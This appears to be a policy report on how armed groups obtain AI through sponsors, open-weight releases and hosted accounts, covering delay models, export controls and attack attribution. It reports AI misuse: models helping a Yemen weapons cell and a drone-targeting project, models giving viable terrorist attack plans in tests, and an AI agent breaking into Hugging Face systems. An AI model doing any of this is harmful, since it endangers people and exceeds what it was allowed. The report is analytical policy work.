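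People with little training already use AI in attacks. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant, and more than 70 people died in them. The count doesn't show that AI made the difference in any of these cases, since many attackers could have managed without it. It does show that slow uptake isn't the same as no uptake, especially among individuals who answer to no organisation.

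The time a group takes to adopt a new AI capability could matter more than the open-weight gap, which is the time the capability takes to reach a downloadable model. Hezbollah and the Islamic State each took about two years to get from a first drone flight to an armed drone. If a group took as long to make serious use of a new AI capability, and the open-weight gap were four months, the whole delay would be 28 months. Doubling the gap would add only four months. But the two-year figure comes from hardware, and software may spread faster. All the misuse Anthropic described in September took place between December 2025 and August 2026, and in that time the Yemen cell, which already had engineers and rockets, got as far as a test firing.

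## Which route is likelier, capability by capability

A group that could get the same AI capability from a sponsor, a download or a hosted account will usually get it from whichever comes first. In Commey's model, the average wait is one divided by the combined yearly rate of all the channels. The chance that channel $j$ wins the race is its share of that total:

$$\Pr(j \text{ comes first}) = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

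Commey uses this formula only for a race between two parties, but it holds for any number of independent channels with constant rates.

Suppose an armed group would get some capability from a sponsor at a rate of 0.1 a year, from open release at 0.8 and from hosted access at 0.6 (these numbers are invented). The group would wait eight months on average to get the capability. Open release would come first 53% of the time, hosted access 40% and the sponsor 7%. The table gives the average wait if someone closes a channel.

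| Channel closed | Average wait in years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Sponsorship | 0.71 |
| Hosted access | 1.11 |
| Open release | 1.43 |
| Open release and hosted access | 10 |

If any one channel can deliver everything the group needs, stopping the sponsor delays the group by about 17 days, so a government that wanted to slow the group down would do better to target the other two channels than the sponsor.

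### When a group needs two things

A guided rocket needs software, but it also needs a motor, sensors and a workshop. Suppose hardware arrives at rate $a$ and a suitable model at rate $b$. Commey notes that a group with several such needs is ready only when the last of them arrives. For two needs with constant rates, the average wait is

$$\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{a+b}$$

The last term is there because adding the two separate waits counts the time before the first arrival twice.

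If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 1.4 (the combined rate of open release and hosted access in the example above), the group waits 2.2 years. If controls on models cut $b$ to 0.2, the wait rises to 5.6 years. Restricting models can therefore delay the group a great deal, even when hardware is initially the slower item to get. Making models even easier to get has much less effect. Doubling $b$ to 2.8 shortens the wait by seven weeks, while doubling the hardware rate shortens it by nearly 11 months. A sponsor that is almost never the first to supply a model could therefore still determine when the group is ready by supplying engines.

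The formula also holds only if the group can pursue both at once. If its engineers can't start on the software until they have the rocket, the total wait is the sum of the two, 2.7 years.

### What the numbers leave out

Commey lists six quantities that his model needs but nobody has measured. The first is how long a capable adversary takes to get an adequate substitute by any route.

One data point is Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist movement with no known state sponsor. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that fighters in Boko Haram and its offshoot, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), were using AI tools by 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so hosted access reached them in little more than a year. That is consistent with a rate of about one a year, but researchers chose to study these groups, and including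 groups that never took up AI would lower the estimate.

Channels can also fail together. A war that cuts off a sponsor's shipments may also cut the group's internet connection, and a provider's crackdown on false accounts can affect both direct customers and resellers. The group then waits longer than the model implies. The rates also change abruptly, since a single large open release can alter what every group can get that week.

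The biggest gap is between access to a model and effective use of it. Kimi K3 fits on a single large server, but its maker recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Commey can add a fixed delay between release and effective use, but he has no data on its length for anyone. The weapons cell in northern Yemen had access to Claude, yet SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) reports that the cell did not succeed in "fielding an operational device". The formulas can help identify which input a group still lacks, but they can't predict when the group will get it.

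### The case for open release

People who expect open release to dominate point out that once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them for free, so an armed group doesn't need a supplier who wants it to have the model. They add that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and that nobody can take back a downloaded model. If all this is right, every group will soon have a nearly current model whatever sponsors and providers do. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, warns that open-source AI is spreading among malicious non-state actors and that policy has not kept pace.

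Copying a model is free, but running the largest ones costs money. Models that are a few months apart in general ability can be much further apart in a particular skill, such as guiding a drone. The known cases also fit this view poorly, since the Yemen cell, the Russian drone team and the suspected ShinyHunters thieves all used a hosted model.

This may reflect who can see misuse more than what groups prefer. Anthropic can read what its customers ask Claude and publish what it finds, but nobody can do the same for a model that a militia runs on its own hardware. The public record will therefore overstate the share of hosted models, even if open ones are just as popular. A group with suitable hardware can still count on having at least the best open model, and a provider that closes the group's accounts can reduce its capability to that level but no lower.

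### The case for sponsorship

The opposite argument is that armed groups lack skilled people and hardware, which sponsors supply, and have never lacked information. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a similar argument that complexity, the need for tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed the spread of nuclear weapons among states. The spread of drones also supports the argument about armed groups, since the groups with a sponsor got the long-range ones.

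The same paper raises the main objection, which is that AI may automate the transfer of tacit knowledge and, combined with 3D printing, may help a buyer get around controlled supply chains. GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026) makes this case using the Yemen cell, which it calls the first publicly documented non-state group to replace an engineering team with a commercial coding agent on this scale. GNET also cites the Russian drone team and suggests there may be a pattern, since two unrelated groups overcame the same shortage in the same way.

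Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, especially since one company chose them for being notable. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* counts six conventional-weapons cases in Anthropic's disclosure: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Only the Yemen case plausibly involves an armed group. The group's members had relevant expertise before they opened an account, so the case shows a model helping a few skilled people do more, and leaves open whether a model can supply skill to people who have none.

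A better objection is that even if skill is scarce, groups may not need a state to supply it. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, held 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that the groups had set up dedicated AI units and organised training in using chatbots, with foreign trainers involved. ASIS International reports that the units had between five and 20 people. It also quotes the study's judgement that the Islamic State has probably given similar training to its other affiliates, because it runs them as one network.

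The judgement about other affiliates is an inference, but the Nigerian case alone shows that a group can need a teacher without needing a sponsor. The trainers could bring their knowledge of chatbots with them but not a factory, so the argument for sponsorship is much stronger for hardware than for skill.

### The case that groups need both

A third view, which draws on Kempkey and colleagues' argument about tacit knowledge, is that the routes supply different parts of the same capability. Groups get the technology from downloads and commercial services, and the experience of using it from sponsors and conflict zones. If no single route supplies everything, and each part is worth more to a group that already has the others, it doesn't make much sense to ask which route dominates.

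This view fits rockets and long-range drones well but attack planning badly, because someone with a laptop and a chatbot has most of what planning takes. It is also too easy to defend after the event, since analysts can split almost any capability into parts and credit them to different suppliers. But it can be tested, because it implies that sponsored groups should pull further ahead of unsponsored ones as models improve, at least where hardware matters. The view is wrong if unsponsored groups start hitting distant targets with weapons they designed with a downloaded model.

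For AI, the idea that the parts reinforce each other remains a forecast, since the known transfers have involved only human skill.

### How open release changes a sponsor's choice

Open release also affects what sponsors do. Suppose a sponsor has a private model and a militia has no other way to get one as good. If we reuse the invented figures for guided missiles, the gain is 6 and the expected harm is 5.1, so the sponsor hands the model over with a margin of 0.9.

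Suppose equally good models become available for download and through hosted accounts, so that the militia would get one unaided at the combined rate of 1.4 a year. By Commey's formula, a gift made today is worth about 25% of its full value after a year, because the militia would probably have a model by then anyway. If the sponsor's gain shrinks in proportion, it falls to about 1.5.

The expected harm also falls. A public model is hard to trace to whoever gave it, so the chance of identification might drop from 60% to 10%. The sponsor also loses nothing if the militia passes on a file that anyone can download. With the other figures unchanged, the expected harm is now 0.6 and the margin is again about 0.9. The sponsor is therefore as willing to make this gift as the earlier one, even though it helps the militia only a quarter as much.

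With other numbers, either effect could be larger, but the two work in opposite directions. After a big open release, sponsors might give more models while each gift makes little difference, so an analyst who only counted gifts could wrongly conclude that sponsors had become more dangerous.

To add much, a sponsor has to supply what armed groups can't download, such as chips, engines, trainers or data from its own wars. Hardware and people are easier to trace than a public model, so fear of retaliation will still restrain sponsors where their help is most useful.

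AI could also create new sponsors. Iran spent four decades building its network of armed groups by providing training, equipment and money. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI might take over much of the routine coordination and planning such a network requires, which would let a state without a network build one faster. They rate this a realistic possibility, but they are less confident in it than in their other claims about terrorism because it has no precedent. AI seems unlikely to replace the trust that Iran's network depends on.

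### Verdicts by capability

The table gives a verdict for each capability as of late 2026. The route that delivers a capability first can differ from the one that adds most. Confidence is high if one well-documented counterexample would not reverse the verdict, and low if it would.

| Capability | Likely to arrive first | Likely to add most | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack planning | Hosted access | Hosted access | High |
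| Cyber intrusion | Hosted access or open release | Hosted access or open release | Moderate |
| Targeting people from what they post | Hosted access or open release | Hosted access or open release | Moderate |
| Targeting military forces | Sponsorship | Sponsorship | Moderate |
| Weapons engineering | Hosted access | Sponsorship | Moderate |
| Autonomous drones, short range | Hosted access, with parts from shops | Hosted access, with parts from shops | Low |
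| Autonomous drones, long range | Sponsorship | Sponsorship | Low |

**Attack planning.** A chatbot can answer follow-up questions like a human adviser and cannot inform on the group, although its provider may be reading the conversation. HSToday reports that both major Boko Haram factions used AI to plan tactics and to review missions afterwards. One former ISWAP member told Juelich that AI-assisted analysis had taught the group to attack with smaller, better-coordinated units. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) also reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A month earlier, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test.

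The high confidence applies to the route. How much AI helps is less certain, because former fighters may credit a chatbot with what they learned from experience or the foreign trainers. Kempkey and colleagues think it a realistic possibility that AI planning help raises the number and success of attacks in the near term, and likely or probable once AI agents become more capable. They expect it to have less effect on the scale of the harm, because attackers still have to obtain materials and get past security.

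**Cyber intrusion.** Sponsors have seldom shared hacking tools with armed groups, and the groups now need such help less. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they get AI systems to carry out an operation, rather than in technical skill. In Anthropic's September cases, a lone activist using stolen access keys kept up a campaign against several victims. A year earlier, such a campaign would have needed many skilled operators.

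The same disclosure contains a reason why sponsors might become more willing to lend their tools. Suspected Russian spies had AI agents that rebuilt their malware whenever a security product detected it. If a state can replace a detected tool that easily, it loses little by lending one. But a client with similar agents would hardly need to borrow it, though a sponsor could still offer access to networks it has already broken into. Confidence is only moderate because a well-run secret transfer would leave no public trace, and the evidence is too thin to rank hosted access against open release.

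**Targeting.** Finding a person from their online posts takes little more than the posts and a model. Open-weight models did nearly as well as closed ones when Anthropic tested whether they could work out where users lived. At least one model reliably placed 8% of the users within a kilometre of home, and most of those users had revealed their location by naming a campus, a venue or a street. An armed group would therefore gain little in targeting by waiting for a better model.

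Finding a ship or a missile battery takes fresh data from sensors that few groups own, as American help to Saudi Arabia illustrates. But companies sell satellite pictures, so a rich group could monitor fixed sites without a sponsor. Anthropic's tests did not cover tracking a target in near real time on a battlefield.

**Weapons engineering.** Hosted models have already been used in this field, before any known gift of AI from a sponsor. Anthropic argues that the danger is real, but it expects shortages of materials and manufacturing equipment to keep limiting groups with few resources, and it accepts that nothing replaces testing on real hardware. A group that needs both rocket motors and code will be held back mostly by the lack of motors. This assessment would change if a group without a sponsor fielded a guided weapon of its own design.

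**Autonomous drones.** The software is easier to obtain than the aircraft. The Russian freelance team designed a system that could choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without a human decision. The team trained the recognition software on combat footage collected from Ukraine, so it did not need a sponsor's archive. In Anthropic's simulated strikes, most models failed against vehicles that blended into their background, but some drones in service avoid this failure by using a separate module to track the target. A group that could buy such a module would have less software to write.

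For long-range drones, the sponsor's advantage is mainly in airframes, engines and flight experience, and the AI would probably come already built into the weapon. Confidence is low for both ranges because the Russian team was not an armed group and no sponsor is publicly known to have given the Houthis an AI-guided drone.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey's main result is that withholding a model delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere, and they may not be the people the developer is worried about. This limits what developers can achieve by not publishing weights, even if open release is often the fastest channel.

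In his illustrative baseline, a sophisticated adversary finds a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, and ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, do so at a rate of 0.70. Withholding therefore gives the adversary an average lead of four and a half months. After a year, an immediate release still has 50% of its full value to the defenders and 39% to the adversary.

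Safeguards on AI models can leave defenders worse off, as an incident in July 2026 showed. An AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models refused because the evidence was full of real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. The obstacle was a safeguard on hosted models, not a decision to withhold weights, but an open model allowed the defenders to get around it.

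The result depends on the adversary finding a substitute faster than the defenders do, and on the model being about equally useful to both. With rates of 0.2 for the adversary and 1.5 for the defenders, release would add 3.7 times as much to the adversary's expected capability after a year as to the defenders'. If a model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release can help the adversary more even when the adversary is quicker to find a substitute.

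Even where the conditions hold, Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. Release also helps opportunistic attackers who would otherwise have had nothing, and nobody can undo it. He compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best most often (44% of combinations), followed by giving selected defenders a head start before publishing (31%), keeping the model under control (18%) and publishing with few restrictions (7%). These shares are not probabilities, and the share for keeping control rose to 32% when he widened the range of assumptions.

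A head start also helps defenders less than its length suggests, because they have to put protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of 0.5 a year and the adversary finds substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, defenders with a one-year head start succeed only 11% of the time.

Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries from opportunistic attackers, and armed groups can resemble either. The Houthis have a sponsor, money and engineers, so they resemble the sophisticated adversary, and withholding weights might delay them by a few months. A small cell with no sponsor is much closer to the opportunistic attackers. Withholding weights would hold it back far more, unless it could get the same help through a hosted account.

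## What export controls can and cannot stop

A developer that withholds a model's weights can later decide to release them. A government can remove that choice with an export control, a law that forbids companies to send certain goods or knowledge abroad without permission. Governments designed these laws for objects that pass through customs, and the laws suit some parts of AI much better than others.

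### How an export control works

The government publishes a list of controlled items, usually defined by something measurable, such as a missile's range or a chip's speed. A company that wants to export a listed item applies for a licence and states who will use it and for what. Officials can refuse the licence or attach conditions. A common condition is a retransfer clause, in which the buyer promises in writing not to pass the item on without the exporting government's consent. *The Fable Fiasco*, from R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, describes how inspectors enforce such conditions. They track items by serial number, assess buyers' storage sites and visit to confirm that each item is where it should be.

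Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if nothing is shipped. Many governments can also block the export of an item that is not on their control lists if the exporter knows that the buyer intends a forbidden use.

Export controls depend on exporters applying for licences. Smugglers don't apply, and a state won't block its own transfers to armed groups it sponsors. The controls therefore restrain a hostile sponsor only indirectly, by limiting what it can buy from other countries.

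### What earlier controls achieved

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, which each member then controls under its own law. In December 2003 its members tightened their rules for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles (MANPADS), agreeing to sell them only to governments or their authorised agents and to decide on each sale separately. A buyer has to store the missiles apart from their firing mechanisms, count them at least once a month and ask the seller before re-exporting any.

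The absence of loose Western-made missiles in the Middle East and North Africa suggests that the rules worked well where they applied. But China, Iran and North Korea do not belong to the arrangement, nor do Sudan and Qatar, through which Chinese missiles reportedly reached Syrian rebels.

Limits on drone exports come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven industrial countries founded in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest rules apply to missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The Houthis' Qasef-1 is far below both limits. Their longest-range drones fly far enough but carry too little, so they fall into a looser category in which members judge each sale on its merits. Iran isn't a member of the regime, so its rules don't bind it. The regime had more effect on its members' own sales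 of large drones. Chinese firms sold armed drones to Middle Eastern governments that the United States had turned down, and in 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules so that it could compete.

Drone parts are even harder to control because most are ordinary goods. In 2023 the United States and the European Union both restricted sales to Iran of parts used in its drones, including some that had never needed a licence, and China began to require licences for certain drone engines, cameras and radios. Buyers can respond by splitting their orders and hiding their identities, as Hezbollah's buyer in Barcelona did, and no licensing office can examine every order for a small engine or a satellite-navigation receiver. Controls haven't stopped the Houthis from building drones, but they make buying parts slower and riskier, and the records that sellers have to keep help the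 police afterwards.

In 2013 Wassenaar's members extended the list to systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, though not to the software itself. They hoped to reach companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The American draft of the rule, published in 2015, alarmed security researchers. A tool for testing a network's defences works in much the same way as a tool for attacking it, so the same definition covered both. Researchers feared that they would need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software maker or discuss an exploit with a colleague in another country. HP's security team withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because the legal position was unclear. The Commerce Department dropped the draft, and in 2017 Wassenaar's members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. An American rule took effect in 2022.

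The cyber controls let governments restrict exports by known vendors. Italy, for example, revoked the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016. The controls did not stop the spread of EternalBlue, because whoever leaked it bypassed the licensing system. Once it was public, the controls no longer covered it, since Wassenaar's lists exempt software and information in the public domain. Governments have applied the same exemption to AI.

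### American rules on chips, weights and access

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and added the first American control on model weights. The control applied to closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, about as many as 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform in three months at typical efficiency. Published models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best published one, because anyone could already download a better model. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open ones improved. By late 2026, when the best open models were only a few months behind the best closed ones, it would have protected little more than the newest closed models.

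The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it also eased its policy on selling chips to China. The default had been to refuse applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200, but officials began to judge them case by case, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States tested the chips first.

Five months later the Commerce Department used export law against hosted models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched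 both models off for everybody. One of the order's legal grounds was a 2018 law on the export of emerging technologies. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The government later approved Mythos 5 for selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). By November Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable to the public.

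The current American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that it formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights. The United States therefore has no standing licence requirement specifically for weights, although the June order suggests it can still act against a single company. The new rule also tightened controls on chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear sellers will divert them, unless the buyer is an American-owned company that qualifies for an exception.

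The new rule also deals with remote access. A company in an embargoed country can avoid the chip controls by renting computing power in a third country, and BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule is meant to close this loophole. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a licence.

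The rule counts computing power as significant above 12 million points on a scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Eighteen H100s, enough to load Kimi K3, are about 2% of that. The rule could hinder a Chinese laboratory or an Iranian ministry that wanted to train a large model abroad, but a militia's front company could rent all the computing power it needed to run one while staying far below the threshold.

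### The European and Chinese positions

The European Union keeps a common list of sensitive goods, and member states issue the export licences. The 2025 list covers some advanced computing chips but not model weights, and the EU has no counterpart to the American rule on remote access. The EU relies more on its AI Act, which regulates models offered on the European market. *Beyond the Binary* describes a voluntary code of practice under the Act that encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, because they can do little to monitor misuse afterwards. These safeguards may make published models safer, but they do not restrict who downloads them.

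China is still deciding how tightly to control AI. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not settled on a balance between openness and controllability, both of which President Xi had just called for. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed to control exports of 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and require licences for AI that helps find software flaws. The commerce ministry's explanation, carried by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), mentions the danger that "non-state actors" could obtain such technology. This makes the draft unusual, since the American rules on chips and weights have mostly been about rival states.

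The draft still leaves the main routes to armed groups open. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes technology that is already public, as well as access to hosted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad, but would get one automatically if it wanted to publish an AI technology. 华尔街见闻's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, says that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered under the interim rules and released models openly. The claim is probably true, even though the commentary was written to reassure foreign customers, because a company can easily confirm or deny that it has published a model.

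The commentary also lists some of the draft's numerical thresholds, including more than $10^{26}$ operations, more than two trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable systems. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold. It is unclear how officials would treat a general-purpose model that can also write malware, since the draft would ban exporting its malware-writing ability but encourage publishing its general-purpose abilities. The consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the technologies concerned before sending them abroad.

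### Instruments and channels

The table sets the main instruments against the four channels. It covers what each instrument could do if governments enforced it reasonably well.

| Instrument | Sponsorship | Open release | Hosted access | Theft and leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Limit the models a sponsor can train | Make the largest models harder to run, with little effect on small ones | No effect on a group that uses the provider's chips | Make a large stolen model harder to run |
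| Limits on remote computing | Limit large-scale training abroad | No effect on small rentals | No effect on ordinary accounts | Little effect |
| Weight licences | Keep legal sales from sponsors | No effect after publication | No effect unless the law treats access as an export | Punish insiders, with little effect on foreign thieves |
| Provider bans and identity checks | Block accounts a sponsor buys, but not its own service | No effect on a group with its own hardware | Strong against known users, weaker against resellers | No effect |
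| Retransfer clauses | Bind only sponsors that accept them | Hard to enforce | Enforceable by closing accounts | No effect |
| Controls on engines and drone parts | Slow shipments and local building | Limit what a group can build with the model's help | Limit what a group can build with the model's help | Limit what a group can build with the model's help |

Chip licences are much better at preventing the training of advanced models than at preventing their use. A smuggler who can move the eighteen chips needed to load Kimi K3 may not be able to move the 32,000 needed to train a model at the $10^{26}$ threshold, and a building that holds 32,000 chips is hard to hide. A sponsor that cannot train its own frontier model could therefore still supply its client with enough hardware to run someone else's. Models small enough to run on a gaming computer need no controlled chips.

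Export licences for model weights would help with a different problem, a developer's sale or gift of a closed model to a government that sponsors armed groups. Such a sale seems unlikely, because American companies guard their best models closely and have little reason to sell the weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) contrasts weights with the Huawei equipment that the United States has been removing from its telephone networks. A government can find and remove a radio mast, but not every copy of a file. The paper adds that a ban on downloads might not be lawful in the United States, and that every restriction Congress has enacted so far applies to the government's own purchases and systems.

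Washington could instead regulate the companies that run open models for customers. Sharma reports that the administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would make it harder for a group without hardware to rent an open model from an American host. The group could still look for a host in another country, though it would have fewer options and might pay more.

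For hosted access, the provider's own checks matter more than a licence. American law already forbids companies to knowingly provide services to designated terrorist groups, so the hard part is recognising them. R Street argues that the June order was based on a misunderstanding of this. People open an account with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for their nationality, and they can disguise their location with a commercial VPN. An American customer could also forward the answers to anyone. Stricter identity checks would stop some careless users and give investigators somewhere to start, but they would be less effective against a reseller that supplies false identities.

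Retransfer clauses have been most useful between governments that expect to do business again. A state that wants more American missiles has a reason to keep its promise not to pass on the last shipment without permission, and inspectors can count what it has. Iran buys no weapons from the United States, so it has no future sales to lose. Published models carry licence terms too, but *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it. Meta would have had little chance of inspecting the researchers' computers to check.

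### Delay and cost

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the strongest case for controls in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare advanced chips to fissile material, which governments track because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without it. On this view, a control can be worthwhile even if some chips get past it. If it keeps the number of states with frontier models small, fewer governments could give one to an armed group, and there are fewer places to steal one from. It also gives software makers more time to fix flaws before an attacker has a model that finds them.

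Some evidence supports this argument. Few sponsors have a frontier developer, and AsiaOne reports that American chip controls have helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them. Controls that slow Chinese laboratories also delay the open models that armed groups can download. This delay is probably the most important effect of chip controls on groups without a sponsor, but it is short compared with the year or two that a group may need to make serious use of a downloaded model.

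Controls can raise costs as well. In Commey's model, an actor that wants a withheld capability chooses how hard to pursue it, and the cost of the pursuit rises with the square of the effort. If the actor cares about the future nearly as much as the present and would get nothing without trying, its rate of success $\lambda$ depends on the cost $c$ of a given effort as follows:

$$\lambda \propto c^{-1/3}$$

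Doubling the cost therefore lowers the rate by only 21%, and halving the rate takes an eightfold increase in cost. The actor responds weakly because a longer wait makes extra effort more valuable. The exact exponent depends on the assumptions, and a poor group may run out of money, which the formula leaves out. But a rich movement such as the Houthis probably behaves roughly this way, so modest increases in the price of chips or accounts are unlikely to slow it much.

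### Lost defence and foreign substitutes

Opponents argue that controls on models hurt the wrong people. The June order cut off foreign governments that were meant to use the models to protect their networks. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) notes that the European Commission had only recently gained access. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the paper that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because this was the time for allies to use the models in cyber defence. Researchers had made much the same complaint about the draft cyber rule in 2015. In both cases the government wrote the rule to cover foreigners in general because it could not identify the dangerous ones.

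The order's defenders could reply that it was temporary and that a brief loss of access is justified if it gives time to repair a faulty safeguard. That is reasonable if the fault was serious, but outsiders cannot judge whether it was because the government never published the order or its evidence.

Foreign substitutes are a bigger problem for controls on models. The Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its weights two weeks later. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed an attack on a software flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In a second test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials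 and Mythos Preview in 6%. Both tests ran in isolated environments, and newer closed models perform better. Even so, restricting Mythos Preview kept that level of skill in exploiting flaws from the public for less than five months.

The same objection applied to drone controls, and the United States eventually loosened them. The objection is weaker for chip controls, because no Chinese company has offered chips as good as Nvidia's in large numbers on the world market, and a factory that could make them takes years and billions of dollars to build. Export controls last longest when the item is hard to make and easy to count. MANPADS fit that description well, advanced chips fit it fairly well, and model weights hardly fit it at all.

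For an armed group that wants to build guided weapons, controls on hardware may therefore work better than controls on AI. In the earlier example, a group waits 2.2 years to get both hardware and a model. Halving the rate at which it can get a model lengthens the wait by about five months, while halving the rate for hardware lengthens it by about 23 months. The rates are invented, but hardware controls cause the longer delay whenever hardware is much harder to get than a model, as it seems to have been for the cell in northern Yemen. Customs officers who look for rocket motors, drone engines and guidance sensors could then delay such a group more than any rule on model weights. Their searches would not hinder a group that wants help planning an attack or breaking into a network, since it needs none of that hardware.

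## Tracing AI-assisted attacks and holding sponsors responsible

After an attack, investigators have to establish who carried it out, who supplied the means, and whether a state is legally responsible. The word "attribution" covers all three questions, so people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others. Two attacks with physical weapons show how much the answers can differ.

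### Abqaiq, 2019

Early on 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities, at Abqaiq and Khurais, and cut Saudi production from 9.8 million barrels a day to about 4.1 million. The Houthis claimed the attack and said they had used ten drones. Within hours, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Iran.

The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2020) inspected the damage and the wreckage, and counted at least 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. It then estimated how far they could have flown:

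$$\text{range} \approx \frac{\text{fuel capacity}}{\text{fuel burned per hour}} \times \text{speed}$$

The panel concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack. Khurais is about 1,000 kilometres from Houthi territory and Abqaiq about 1,200, beyond the estimated range of both weapons. The drone carried 25 litres of fuel and burned about 8.2 litres an hour, so it could fly for roughly three hours. At 180 to 210 kilometres an hour, it could cover 630 kilometres at most. A second tank, which one government reported but the panel never saw, would raise that to 900. The missile could fly about 800 kilometres. The weapons had also arrived from the north, whereas Yemen lies to the south.

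The type of weapon could not have shown where this attack came from because, according to the panel, the same kinds of drone and missile had hit other Saudi targets in attacks that did seem to come from Yemen. The panel also did not say who had launched this attack. The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report* notes that the panel stopped short of blaming Iran.

UN officials in New York separately investigated where the weapons came from. In December 2019, the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2019) still could not confirm that they were Iranian. Six months later, the next report, the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020), concluded that they were. The maker of two fuel-pressure sensors found in the cruise missiles had exported them to its distributor in Iran in March 2018. Missile sections that the US Navy had seized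 from a boat in the Arabian Sea carried the same reference numbers and project labels as the wreckage. The evidence on the drones included an ignition coil that had been exported to Iran in 2016 and was found in the debris of an earlier attack with the same type of drone.

Iran replied that its government had no duty to monitor trade in such sensors. Its foreign minister said the United States had coerced the UN officials into relying on "forged documents", according to Crisis Group.

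Nine months of work established that the weapons were Iranian, but no UN body has named the attackers and no international court has ruled on Iran's responsibility. A state is legally responsible for its own armed forces, so Iran would be responsible if its soldiers fired the weapons, but if a client group did, Iran's responsibility would depend on how closely it controlled that group.

### MH17

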